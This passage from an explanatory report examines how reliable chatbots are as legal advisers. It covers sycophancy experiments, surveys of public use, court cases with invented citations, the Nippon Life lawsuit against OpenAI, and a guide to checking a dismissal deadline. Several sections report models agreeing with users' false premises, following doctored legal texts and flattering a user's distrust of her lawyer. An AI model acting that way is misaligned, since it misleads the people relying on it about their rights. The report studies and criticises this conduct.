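GPT-5.5, the best model, covered 84% of the relevant facts but scored only 58% for handling them correctly, which included correcting the client's version where necessary. Models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or volunteered little. Zhang and colleagues point out that these clients need guidance most.

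The clients were simulated and other models did the grading, so the scores are only a rough guide to what would happen with real people. The low scores also have causes besides sycophancy, such as missed questions and weak legal analysis. A better test of sycophancy would give a model the same dispute twice, told once by the tenant and once by the landlord, and check whether its account of the law changed.

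Misleading documents can have a similar effect. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about how EU laws amend, repeal or extend one another, and gave models legal texts with altered details, such as dates, exceptions or which rule takes priority. The models tended to follow the altered texts over what they had learned in training, even though the instructions allowed them to disregard text that seemed misleading.

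Larger models were worse at resisting the altered texts. Molfetta and colleagues link this to larger models being better at following instructions. But most of the models were fairly small, and the alterations were designed to deceive. The closest everyday case is a tenant who pastes in a landlord's letter that misstates the law and asks what to do.

Not every test has found much sycophancy. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected false premises, and three of the five chatbots in the Which? test corrected the mistaken savings allowance. But a user with a mistaken belief can't tell whether a chatbot that agrees has checked the belief or just gone along with it. An answer that contradicts the user may deserve more attention than one that agrees, since sycophancy can't explain the disagreement.

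### Whose advice people would act on

If the outward signs are unreliable, it matters whether people without legal training can recognize good advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 288 UK residents. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on posts to a British legal advice forum, and got short answers from GPT-4o and three lawyers.

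In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each answer.

| Group | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown, first experiment | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |

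People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice. The difference was about half a point, and about a quarter of a point in a second experiment with 78 new people. When people knew the source, there was no significant difference. The preference is modest, and the most striking result may be that people rated both kinds of advice highly.

In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether each text came from a lawyer or a model, and they could only just tell the difference. Given one text of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

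Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, so their results don't show whether people can tell good legal advice from bad. To test that, researchers would have to show people correct and incorrect answers in the same style and see whether their willingness to act changed. The preference for GPT-4o isn't evidence of better advice either. The law professors who preferred models' answers to their colleagues' in the contracts study could at least judge the law.

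Style may partly explain the preference for GPT-4o's answers. They averaged 124 words, compared with 170 for the lawyers' answers, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also tend to set out both sides and warn against certainty, which can make people less inclined to act on careful advice. The comparison was somewhat artificial, because lawyers rarely advise clients in a single paragraph, and it included only three lawyers.

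The printed examples show what a reader could miss. In one, a man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained what the section supposedly prohibited. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking traffic orders for particular roads. The lawyer also noticed that the question didn't make clear whether the man had been driving.

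Another person asked about a metal fence after the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council, which would mean giving up the metal fence. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its color or material, unless the home is a listed building or in a protected area, so the homeowner might be able to keep it. Both replies cite real planning legislation.

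## What surveys, shared chats and court records show about reliance

Schneiders and colleagues asked people how confident they would feel acting on advice about a stranger's legal problem. Surveys and court records show more about what people do with their own legal problems. About one in six UK adults with a recent legal dispute asked a chatbot about it, and nearly all of them also used other sources of help. Courts in dozens of countries have caught litigants and lawyers relying on citations that a model invented. There is still hardly any evidence on how often a chatbot's legal advice leaves people better or worse off.

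### Who asks chatbots, and for what

The one-in-six figure comes from a study by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) announced the results in September. The researchers surveyed 3,287 UK adults in December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 1,428 who reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it.

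The sample matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who take paid surveys online are probably more comfortable with chatbots than average, so the survey may overstate the UK figure. The share for a dispute that starts today may well be higher than the survey found, though, because the two years it covers go back to around the start of 2024, when fewer people used chatbots.

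Among people with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. JUSTICE found that disputes were about equally common at all ages, so the gap isn't explained by young people having more legal problems.

Seventy-seven of the 233 users shared conversations with the researchers. Many of these conversations were about faulty goods, refunds, tenancy deposits, evictions or disputes with neighbors, and others concerned dismissal, family law, medical negligence or debt. Britain's publicly funded legal aid covers few of these problems.

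The most common use was asking directly about rights and options. One person wrote, "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit […] What do i do?" Others asked what happens in court or where to send a complaint.

People also used chatbots heavily for drafting. Some pasted in a letter and asked for a more forceful or friendlier version, and others had the chatbot write the whole letter. One person asked for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a former home.

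A few users already had lawyers and used the chatbot to understand or check their lawyers' work. One pasted in an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another was unhappy that a conveyancing solicitor had used Google Maps to verify the height of a building.

In many of the conversations, people also asked for reassurance. JUSTICE is concerned that people who ask for comfort and legal help together may get less reliable advice, because chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs. One participant described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment, a question that encourages a sycophantic answer.

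The researchers did not assess the quality of the replies, so the study does not show how many of the 77 people got sound answers. Participants also chose which conversations to share, and may have kept back the most private ones or those that went badly.

### Whether chatbots replace lawyers

Only 6% of the chatbot users, or about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as friends, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who use several sources don't necessarily check one against another, and a search engine may show them another AI-written summary.

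Chatbot users were less likely than non-users to have seen a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). In samples of this size, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that chatbots kept people away from solicitors. The chatbot users were younger and more likely to be male and employed, and their disputes may have been less serious. Some may have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a solicitor. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely than non-users to have used a legal advice helpline or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice.

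For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no professional help. Solicitor News' *LSB warns of consumer protection gap in AI legal services* reports that about 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem don't get professional help, often because of cost, complexity or not knowing where to look.

When people do have a lawyer, a chatbot can add to the bill. Davies (2026), a criminal defense lawyer in Kansas, writes in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* that clients with one question sometimes send 20 pages of AI research. Davies gives the example of a chatbot that cites a promising Tennessee ruling to someone charged in Kansas. The lawyer then has to read the ruling, check whether Kansas follows the same rule and compare the facts before learning what happened between the client and the police.

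### What people have done and what they would consider

Other surveys give higher figures than JUSTICE, mostly because they measure something else, such as willingness to use AI. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) says that 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% would consider it. In Britain, 39% of 2,000 people surveyed by the price comparison website Uswitch said they would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor (Rose, 2026, *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*).

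| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults with a dispute in the past two years | Used a chatbot for that dispute | 16.3% |
| US adults | Have used AI to answer a legal question | 24% |
| US adults | Have not, but would consider it | 40% |
| US consumers | Would consult AI before contacting a lawyer | 46% |
| People in the Uswitch survey | Would consider AI instead of a solicitor | 39% |

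Clio's 24% doesn't show that Americans rely on chatbots more than the British do, because the two surveys counted different uses. Clio's figure covers all adults, whether or not they had a legal problem, and a legal question could be anything from a serious dispute to curiosity about a television drama. The 233 users in the JUSTICE sample are 7% of everyone surveyed, but that figure leaves out anyone who asked a chatbot about the law without being in a dispute.

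Clio sells software to law firms, including AI features, and its report is also marketing. It gains if lawyers believe that their clients are turning to AI and that they need to keep up. The 24% is still plausible given how many people use chatbots. The 46% deserves less weight because people were saying what they would do about an imaginary legal problem, and they may act differently when they have a real one.

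Uswitch also found that 18% of people had made a personal decision based only on a chatbot's advice. That is three times the share of JUSTICE's chatbot users who relied on the chatbot alone, but it covers decisions on any subject. Nearly a quarter of those who had asked AI for advice, again on any subject, said that wrong guidance had caused them a real problem. This can include only the mistakes they noticed.

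### Court decisions about invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known public record of AI errors in court, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up. Most involve citations to cases that don't exist, but some involve false quotations or real cases that a party misdescribed. The list includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and it isn't meant to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

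The database held 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells access to American legal texts. The rest came from dozens of other countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Israel and Brazil. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about the database, reported 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025. Part of this growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully, and from readers sending cases to Charlotin.

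In Vaquill's count of the American cases, self-represented litigants accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%), with one case in both groups. About 20 involved only others, such as expert witnesses and judges. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who analyzed the database in 2025, as linking the large number of self-represented litigants to the cost of lawyers. Most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so it is no surprise that they use free or cheap AI tools.

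Lawyers still account for a large share of the cases, given that their job includes checking citations. Vaquill counted four American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Only 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases are marked with a professional sanction, and others ended with a warning.

The database is of little use for judging which tools are safest. It doesn't name the tool in most of the cases involving American lawyers. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 cases, and about half of those involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, which could simply reflect how many people use them. Roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis.

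### A man without a lawyer in Western Australia

One of the earliest entries, from May 2023, concerns a Mr. Nash, who represented himself in a criminal appeal in Western Australia. He wanted the court to transfer the proceedings to another state and cited authorities for its power to do so. The Court of Appeal found that it had no such power and that the authorities "do not exist; they are fictitious". It dismissed the appeal and imposed no financial penalty.

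The court noted that Nash may have had help with the later submissions, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT, so it isn't certain that AI was used. It is also unclear whether Nash lost the appeal because of the false citations. The judges also found that none of the submissions explained coherently what the trial judge had got wrong, and that the new evidence showed no miscarriage of justice. With a better tool, Nash might have learned that the transfer argument was hopeless, but the ruling doesn't show that a better argument was available.

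Other self-represented people have paid more. In June 2023, in Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association, a court in Maine dismissed a complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and ordered the plaintiff, whose filings contained two invented cases, to pay legal fees and costs.

### State Farm's lawyers

LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, a story by the news organization CalMatters, describes an instructive recent case. A fire damaged the home of Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, a postal worker in Carson, California, and a storm damaged it again during repairs. Meni-Siliga blamed the insurance company State Farm for delays, sued it and others in 2024, and later lost the house to foreclosure. Lawyers defending State Farm in the lawsuit admitted that AI had generated fake cases.

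In August 2026, Meni-Siliga's lawyers told the court that State Farm's filings cited cases that didn't exist. Jacquelene Robinson, one of the insurer's outside lawyers, confirmed that seven invented citations appeared across eight filings, along with wrong case names and quotations that weren't in the cases cited. Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool for legal work, and wrote that she had mistakenly believed it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself. Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer, apologized and said he hadn't known that anyone had used AI.

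Irys's current documentation describes a search of American cases and a separate function that checks whether a citation exists and is still good law, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. The company also promotes Irys as an alternative to Westlaw. It isn't known which version Robinson used or which functions it had. But a lawyer could easily assume that a professional tool had already run a check that the user still had to request.

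A real connection to a legal database wouldn't have removed the risk either. In Farris, which a US federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

A chatbot's confident error can harm people who have never used one. Meni-Siliga had lawyers who looked up the citations, but a self-represented homeowner facing the same eight filings might have assumed that an insurer's law firm had cited real cases, and perhaps given up.

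### A parking charge that went away

Chatbots have also helped people in disputes, although it is hard to prove how much. The clearest recent example is Rafal Goral, a British driver who used ChatGPT to fight a private parking charge. InternetUA's *Три роки погроз судом* (2026) describes his case in detail, relaying a report from The Independent.

Goral parked in Newquay, Cornwall, in August 2023. He says he queued for a payment machine that turned out to take only cash, then had to download an app over a weak phone signal. Smart Parking charged him £100 because he had paid 16 minutes after driving in. Goral appealed and says he got no reply. Debt collectors then raised the demand to £170 and threatened court action. He turned down an offer to settle for £60, and he estimates that the claim grew to about £300.

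Whenever a letter arrived, Goral uploaded it to ChatGPT and asked how to respond, whom to contact and which arguments to use. A few weeks before the hearing scheduled for October 2026, he received an email saying the case was closed.

Goral got the result he wanted, and LADbible's *Man wins £100 parking fine battle after three years by using ChatGPT* (2026) and TechRadar's *‘I did it all with the help of AI’* presented it as a win, but no judge ruled on his arguments. Tech Times UK's *Man Uses ChatGPT to Fight Parking Charge That Rose to £300* (2026) notes that Smart Parking's reasons for withdrawing are unclear. The company may have thought it would lose, or it may have decided that a claim it had been willing to settle for £60 wasn't worth a hearing.

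ChatGPT probably did help Goral. Many people would have paid after the first threat of court, and having a reply ready for each letter must have made it easier to hold out for three years. But if the case had gone to a hearing and he had lost, he might have owed several times the £60 he had refused to pay. A driver who followed similar advice and lost would be much less likely to appear in the news.

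### Why the court cases give no error rate

The database can't give an error rate, because it records only some of the documents that contained errors and doesn't record how many documents people wrote with AI in total. If there were 2,000 false filings, the error rate would be 10% if people had written 20,000 filings with AI, but 0.1% if they had written two million. Nobody knows how many people use AI to write court documents, but the total number of claims is large. According to JUSTICE's press release, there were 415,807 County Court claims in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

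That number was 30% higher than at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. JUSTICE warns that this is only a correlation, because the courts were also recovering from the pandemic, among other things.

The count of false filings is also incomplete. When the database held 719 cases, Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) described that as a tiny number relative to all American litigation, but added that the danger lies in the cases courts don't detect. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that there were probably many more cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025).

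For the same reason, we can't tell from the counts of 885 self-represented litigants and 587 lawyers which group makes more mistakes. To compare them, we would need to know how many AI-assisted documents each group filed and how often someone checked those documents.

Some errors are also much more likely than others to end up in the database. A judge who can't find a cited case has clear evidence that something is wrong. An answer that cites a real statute but leaves out an exception is harder to spot, and a judge who does spot it will usually treat it as an ordinary bad argument, with no reason to suspect AI. Yet nearly all the errors in the comparison of Los Angeles, London and Sydney involved real laws. So the number of court cases about invented citations could fall as models improve, even if people still get plenty of wrong advice.

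### People who never reach a court

Court records cover only disputes that someone brings to court. A tenant who wrongly believes that a landlord is entitled to keep the deposit may give up without suing. If a chatbot tells someone that a deadline is later than it is, a court might record that the claim came late, but probably not why. Court records also miss successes, such as a landlord returning a deposit after receiving a letter that a chatbot helped write.

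The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned a survey of 2,196 adults that provides some of the only evidence on people who decide not to act (Rose, 2026, in *LeO*). About 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, and 54% of those had used AI to help. Among people who used AI to decide whether to complain, 47% said it influenced them not to, and 32% said it influenced them to go ahead.

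This result counts against the idea that chatbots mainly encourage people to fight, but it comes from a fairly small group. No more than about 260 people in the survey had used AI for a complaint. The Ombudsman also does not know what the AI told them. Some may have been right to drop a hopeless complaint, and others may have given up a good one.

The Ombudsman also reviewed its complaint files and found signs of AI use, such as heavy bolding and legal references that nobody could verify, in 51% of them. These signs are imperfect, since people can write badly formatted complaints without help. Clear, focused complaints written with AI could make a dispute easier to resolve, but long, legalistic ones could hide the main issue. In the survey, three quarters of those who used AI said it helped them understand how to complain and made them more confident.

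A person can also get the law right and still choose a poor course of action. Evans (2026), in *AI as a Legal Advisor*, describes a client at a university law clinic in Sussex who had apparently used AI to learn her rights in a complicated area of family law. She was set on going to court and hadn't considered mediation, although the clinic's supervising solicitor said most solicitors treat court as a last resort. Evans, a law student, suspects AI tools can push people toward court, but without the conversation, readers can't tell whether the chatbot never mentioned mediation or the client ignored it.

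JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab plan to interview some participants again, which may show whether people acted on the answers and how their disputes ended. Those interviews would be much more informative if lawyers graded the replies in the 77 shared conversations, so that the researchers could compare the outcomes of good and bad advice.

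## How a consumer can check a legal answer

Most of the legal rules that ordinary people need are on free official websites, so a person without legal training can check a good part of a chatbot's answer. The question has to produce something checkable, and the reading afterwards takes some care, because a rule can be genuine and still not fit the case. It makes sense to take the steps in this order:

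| Step | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the place and the date of the event | Another jurisdiction's rule, a repealed rule |
| 2. State the facts neutrally | An accepted false premise |
| 3. Ask which facts would change the answer | A missing exception, a wrong guess about the user's situation |
| 4. Ask for the exact provision | A vague answer that nobody can check |
| 5. Open the provision on an official site | An invented provision |
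| 6. Check that it is in force, applies to the case and supports the claim | A repealed rule, a real provision that does not support the claim |
| 7. Look for exceptions and deadlines | A missing exception, a missed time limit |

### Asking about a dismissal in Leeds

The time limit for an unfair dismissal claim in Great Britain is a good example because it changed on October 1, 2026, when the Employment Rights Act 2025 lengthened it from three months less a day to six months less a day. The longer limit applies only if the time starts to run on or after that date, according to *Employment tribunal time limits* from Acas, the public body that gives free advice on rights at work. For unfair dismissal, the time starts on the "effective date of termination", which is almost always the last day of the notice period or, if the employer gave no notice, the day of the dismissal.

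Suppose an employer in Leeds gives a warehouse worker notice on September 10, 2026, and the job ends on October 9. The worker, who has been there for three years, types: "My boss unfairly sacked me in September. I've got three months to claim, right?" The question names no country, gives the month of the notice instead of the month the job ended, and invites the chatbot to agree with a guess. A chatbot that accepted both the month and the guess would put the deadline in December, when the worker has until April 8, 2027.

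A better version is: "I worked in Leeds, England. On September 10, 2026, my employer gave me notice, and my job ended on October 9, 2026. How long do I have to claim unfair dismissal?" The place and both dates help the model, or its search, pick the right rule. This version also leaves out the guess about three months, so the model can't simply repeat it.

The worker should then ask which facts would change the answer. A good reply would mention length of service. According to the British government's guidance *Unfair dismissal rights*, an employee needs two years' service to claim "ordinary" unfair dismissal, falling to six months for jobs that end on or after January 1, 2027. The Leeds worker qualifies. A colleague who left on the same day with 14 months' service would have the same six-month deadline but probably couldn't bring an ordinary claim, so a chatbot could give that colleague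 the correct deadline and still leave them badly misinformed. Employees are protected against discrimination and some automatically unfair reasons for dismissal from their first day.

The deadline can also depend on where in Great Britain the job was. A worker whose employer failed to pay for the notice period may also have a claim for breach of contract. *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase*, a page by the trade union law firm Thompsons, gives a later starting date for the longer limit on contract claims in Scotland, where it covers only jobs that ended on or after November 9, 2026. A worker whose job in Glasgow ended on October 20 would have until April 19, 2027, to claim unfair dismissal but only until January 19 to bring the contract claim. If that worker relied on an answer of "six months" for both claims, they could miss the January deadline and lose the notice pay.

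### Reading the official text

A chatbot asked for the provision should name section 111 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which is on legislation.gov.uk, the official website for British statutes. On September 10, 2026, the version there still gave a period of "three months beginning with the effective date of termination". That was the law on the day the Leeds worker received notice, but a worker who looked it up that afternoon would have got the wrong deadline.

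The page carried a notice above the text with the date up to which the editors had checked it and a warning that other changes might come into force later. The site also publishes lists of amendments. In May 2026 its *Changes to Legislation Results* for the 2025 Act marked many of them "Not yet", meaning the editors hadn't put the new wording into the text of the older law. A reader who sees such a notice should look for the change before relying on the text below it.

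The small letters "E+W+S" after the section's heading show that it applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own employment law. *Tribunal claims and rules*, a page on the consumer legal site MyLawyer, puts Northern Ireland under the new six-month limit, but its next paragraph appears to give employees there three months, and a chatbot could repeat either statement.

The statute alone would also leave out the worker's first step. Section 111 requires the complaint to reach the tribunal in time, and its only sign of an earlier step is a cross-reference to another section. Acas explains that a person normally has to notify Acas first, and that doing so before the time limit runs out pauses the limit until conciliation ends. Conciliation can now last up to 12 weeks, according to Thompsons. For someone who isn't a lawyer, it is probably best to read the official guidance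 first and use the statute to confirm it.

The last step is to look for exceptions and other deadlines, and here there are several:

- An internal grievance or appeal doesn't stop the clock, however long the employer takes over it.
- In some unfair dismissal cases, an employee can ask for "interim relief", but has only seven days to do so.
- A tribunal can accept a late claim if it was "not reasonably practicable" to bring it in time. Acas warns that tribunals enforce the limits strictly in most cases, so nobody should plan on this.

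### How a correct answer became wrong

Until September 30, 2026, "three months less a day" was the right answer for an ordinary unfair dismissal. Now it depends on a single day:

| Job ended | Time limit | Last day to notify Acas |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2026 | 3 months less a day | December 29, 2026 |
| October 1, 2026 | 6 months less a day | March 31, 2027 |

In early December 2026, a chatbot can therefore harm a worker by answering either three months or six. If the Leeds employer had dismissed the worker without notice on September 10, the time limit would run out on December 9, and an answer of six months would sound up to date but make the worker miss it. The job actually ended on October 9, so an answer of three months might lead the worker to give up in January, with three months left to claim.

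The official pages changed as well. The April 15 version of the government's timetable for the reforms, *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), gave the start date for the new limits as "no earlier than October 2026". The July 16 version set it as October 1, according to a law firm's tracker, Addleshaw Goddard's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The change log on the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026) lists nine updates between February and October. In between, lawyers had to work out the timing from other documents, and Forsters' *Extension of time limits* described clarity as arriving "by the back door".

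Law firms and charities have pages online that were accurate when published but are now out of date. In April, *Employment Tribunal time limits extended to six months* (Rawlinson, 2026) correctly described the three-month limit as current. An older table for advice clinics, LawWorks' *Limitation periods*, gives three months for a complaint about written reasons for dismissal. Even careful recent sources differ in detail. Addleshaw Goddard says the longer limit covers "all claims", while the employers' organization Make UK says it covers most claims and that separate regulations dealt with some of the others, including breach of contract.

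So the reader needs a page that gives the rule for the date the job ended, as the Acas page does, rather than just "the current limit". If the date or the rule is still unclear, it is safest to act by the earliest deadline that could apply. The Leeds worker could notify Acas by December 9, which is three months less a day from the notice. Notifying Acas is free, and doing it early does far less harm than doing it late.

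### Which?'s advice, and whether to ask a second chatbot

Which? published five pieces of advice with its 2025 test: define the question, refine it, demand to see sources, get a second and third opinion, and remember that experts still matter. It recommends stating the jurisdiction, such as England and Wales or Scotland, and turning on web search where a tool offers it. Much of this advice matches the steps above, but it doesn't mention the date of the event, which determines the answer to the dismissal question.

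Which? also suggests telling a tool to use only trusted sources, but its own test shows that this isn't enough. Copilot listed Which? as a source for one travel answer but gave different advice. When the researchers asked about claiming a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and companies that charge high fees. It is safer to find the official site independently than to follow a chatbot's link.

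The suggestion to try two or three tools is of limited use because models often make the same mistakes, as the Colombian multiple-choice results showed. Three chatbots trained on years of pages about the three-month limit could all repeat it, so their agreement would give the Leeds worker little reason to trust the answer. But if one answers three months and another six, the worker knows to check the time limit.

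Someone who tries a second chatbot should ask the same neutral question in a new conversation, without pasting in the first answer, because the model may also agree with that answer. But the Acas page is a better check than any number of chatbots, and reading it takes less time than comparing their answers.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Trials of the whole procedure are hard to find, so the case for it rests on evidence about some steps and reasoning about the rest.

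The sycophancy experiments fairly directly support asking the question in neutral wording, though most of them tested general facts, not law. If the question names the place, the model doesn't have to assume a country, but this doesn't help if the model never learned the relevant rule.

The best evidence for including a date in a question comes from the French tax experiment, but in that experiment the researchers' software selected the right version of the law. Typing a date into an ordinary chatbot may help much less, because its search may not be able to filter pages by the law's date.

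The advice to ask a chatbot which facts would change its answer is based mainly on reasoning. Asking directly seems likely to bring out some of the facts that chatbots fail to ask for, but the lawyers' review of chatbot conversations didn't test this. Asking also can't uncover an exception that the model has no information about.

Asking for a provision probably does little to make the answer more accurate, but it gives the reader something to check. Opening and reading each cited provision worked for the two lawyers in the three-city comparison, but it is much less certain to work for a tenant or a warehouse worker. It is easy to check that a section exists, but noticing that it covers shops and not homes, or that it is about to change, takes patience and some luck.

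Researchers could test the steps in a simple trial. They would teach the steps to half the participants, give everyone a mix of right and wrong legal answers, and count how many errors each group caught and how many correct answers it rejected.

### When to ask a person

The steps suit problems where a mistake would do little harm or where there is time to correct it. A person should try to get human advice when a deadline is close or unclear, when court papers have arrived, or when they could lose their liberty, immigration status, home, contact with their children or a large sum of money. Mistakes in these cases are hard to reverse, and the outcome often depends on facts that a person without legal training wouldn't think to mention.

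Which? goes further and recommends getting professional advice before making any legal decision. That is unrealistic for the many people who can't afford it. According to the government's *Unfair dismissal factsheet*, the median award for unfair dismissal in 2023/24 was £6,746. At an illustrative rate of £250 an hour, ten hours of a solicitor's time would cost £2,500, or 37% of that award. Employment tribunals don't usually order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, so even a worker who won would normally have to pay the solicitor themselves.

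A short conversation about the deadline and the strength of the claim may be better value than full representation, and may be free. The Acas helpline explains how time limits work, though Acas says that someone who needs an exact date might need legal advice. Trade unions often provide lawyers for their members. Some home insurance policies cover employment disputes, which many policyholders don't realize. Citizens Advice, law centres and university clinics give free advice, but demand is high and people may have to wait. Legal Choices' free guide, *Implementation timetable for the Employment Rights Act 2025*, provides background but warns that some later dates may change.

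For several of the most serious problems in England and Wales, free help is easier to get than people expect:

- Anyone whom the police are questioning at a police station can have a free solicitor, whatever their income.
- People at risk of losing their home can get free advice through the government's Housing Loss Prevention Advice Service.
- Parents can get legal aid without a means test when a council applies to take their child into care.
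- People with immigration problems can look for an adviser on the Immigration Advice Authority's register, which matters because unregistered advisers are breaking the law.

In the United States, legal aid organizations help people on low incomes with civil cases, and many courts run self-help centers. Courts appoint lawyers for criminal defendants who can't afford one, but people in eviction or immigration cases have no general right to a free lawyer. Australia has community legal centres and tenants' advice services in every state.

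A chatbot can make a half-hour appointment with an adviser more useful by turning a long story into a one-page list of dates, documents and questions. The person should check the list against the original letters. The adviser can then read it in the first few minutes.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

A solicitor in England and Wales must act in the client's best interests, provide a competent service and keep the client's affairs confidential. The Solicitors Regulation Authority also requires law firms to insure themselves against negligence claims. If a solicitor told the Leeds worker that the limit was a year, and the worker missed the real deadline, the worker could sue for the value of the lost claim, and there would be an insurer to pay.

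The worker could instead complain to the firm and, if it didn't resolve the complaint within eight weeks, go to the Legal Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's service is free, and it can order a firm to pay compensation. The regulator handles misconduct. The client still has to show that the service was poor, and a client whose solicitor let a weak dismissal claim expire hasn't lost much. These protections also depend on who gives the advice. People in England and Wales can sell many kinds of legal advice without belonging to a regulated profession, so it is worth checking the regulator's register before paying anyone.

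A chatbot user has much less recourse if the answer is wrong. In its American terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Terms differ between countries and consumer law can override parts of them, but a free user who lost a dismissal claim because of a wrong answer would find it hard and expensive to seek compensation.

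In October 2025, OpenAI published a usage policy that barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, "such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" (quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). Some news reports took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering legal questions, but OpenAI denied it and said the model's behavior hadn't changed. The policy restricts what users may do, so OpenAI can cite it against a user who relied on an answer, but it doesn't assure users that an answer is correct.

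Regulators can act against misleading advertising. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers. The FTC's final order, issued in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It also barred the company from claiming, without evidence, that the service performs like a human lawyer. The case was about what DoNotPay promised, so it is little help to someone who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot that makes no such promise.

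A lawsuit in Chicago raises the question of whether a chatbot's maker can be responsible for its advice. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and later came to doubt the settlement, according to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026). Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to try to reopen the case. In March 2026 the insurer sued OpenAI for interference with the settlement contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*.

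In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the complaint belongs with the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)). If a court accepted that argument, responsibility would fall on the person least able to judge the advice. But the plaintiff is Nippon, the insurer, so even if it won everything it asked for, Dela Torre, the user, would get nothing for having followed the chatbot.

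*Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the case, argues that the main failure was the chatbot's design rather than hallucination. It says the chatbot validated Dela Torre's distrust of her lawyer, whom she then fired, and that OpenAI had built in nothing to make it refuse. The point about sycophancy is fair, and checking citations wouldn't have solved that problem. But a chatbot that refused every question about a person's own case would also turn away the Leeds worker, who needs to know a date and may have nobody else to ask that evening.

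*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill, under discussion when Nippon sued, that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Depending on what counts as posing, the bill might not cover a chatbot that describes itself as an AI and then states the wrong time limit.
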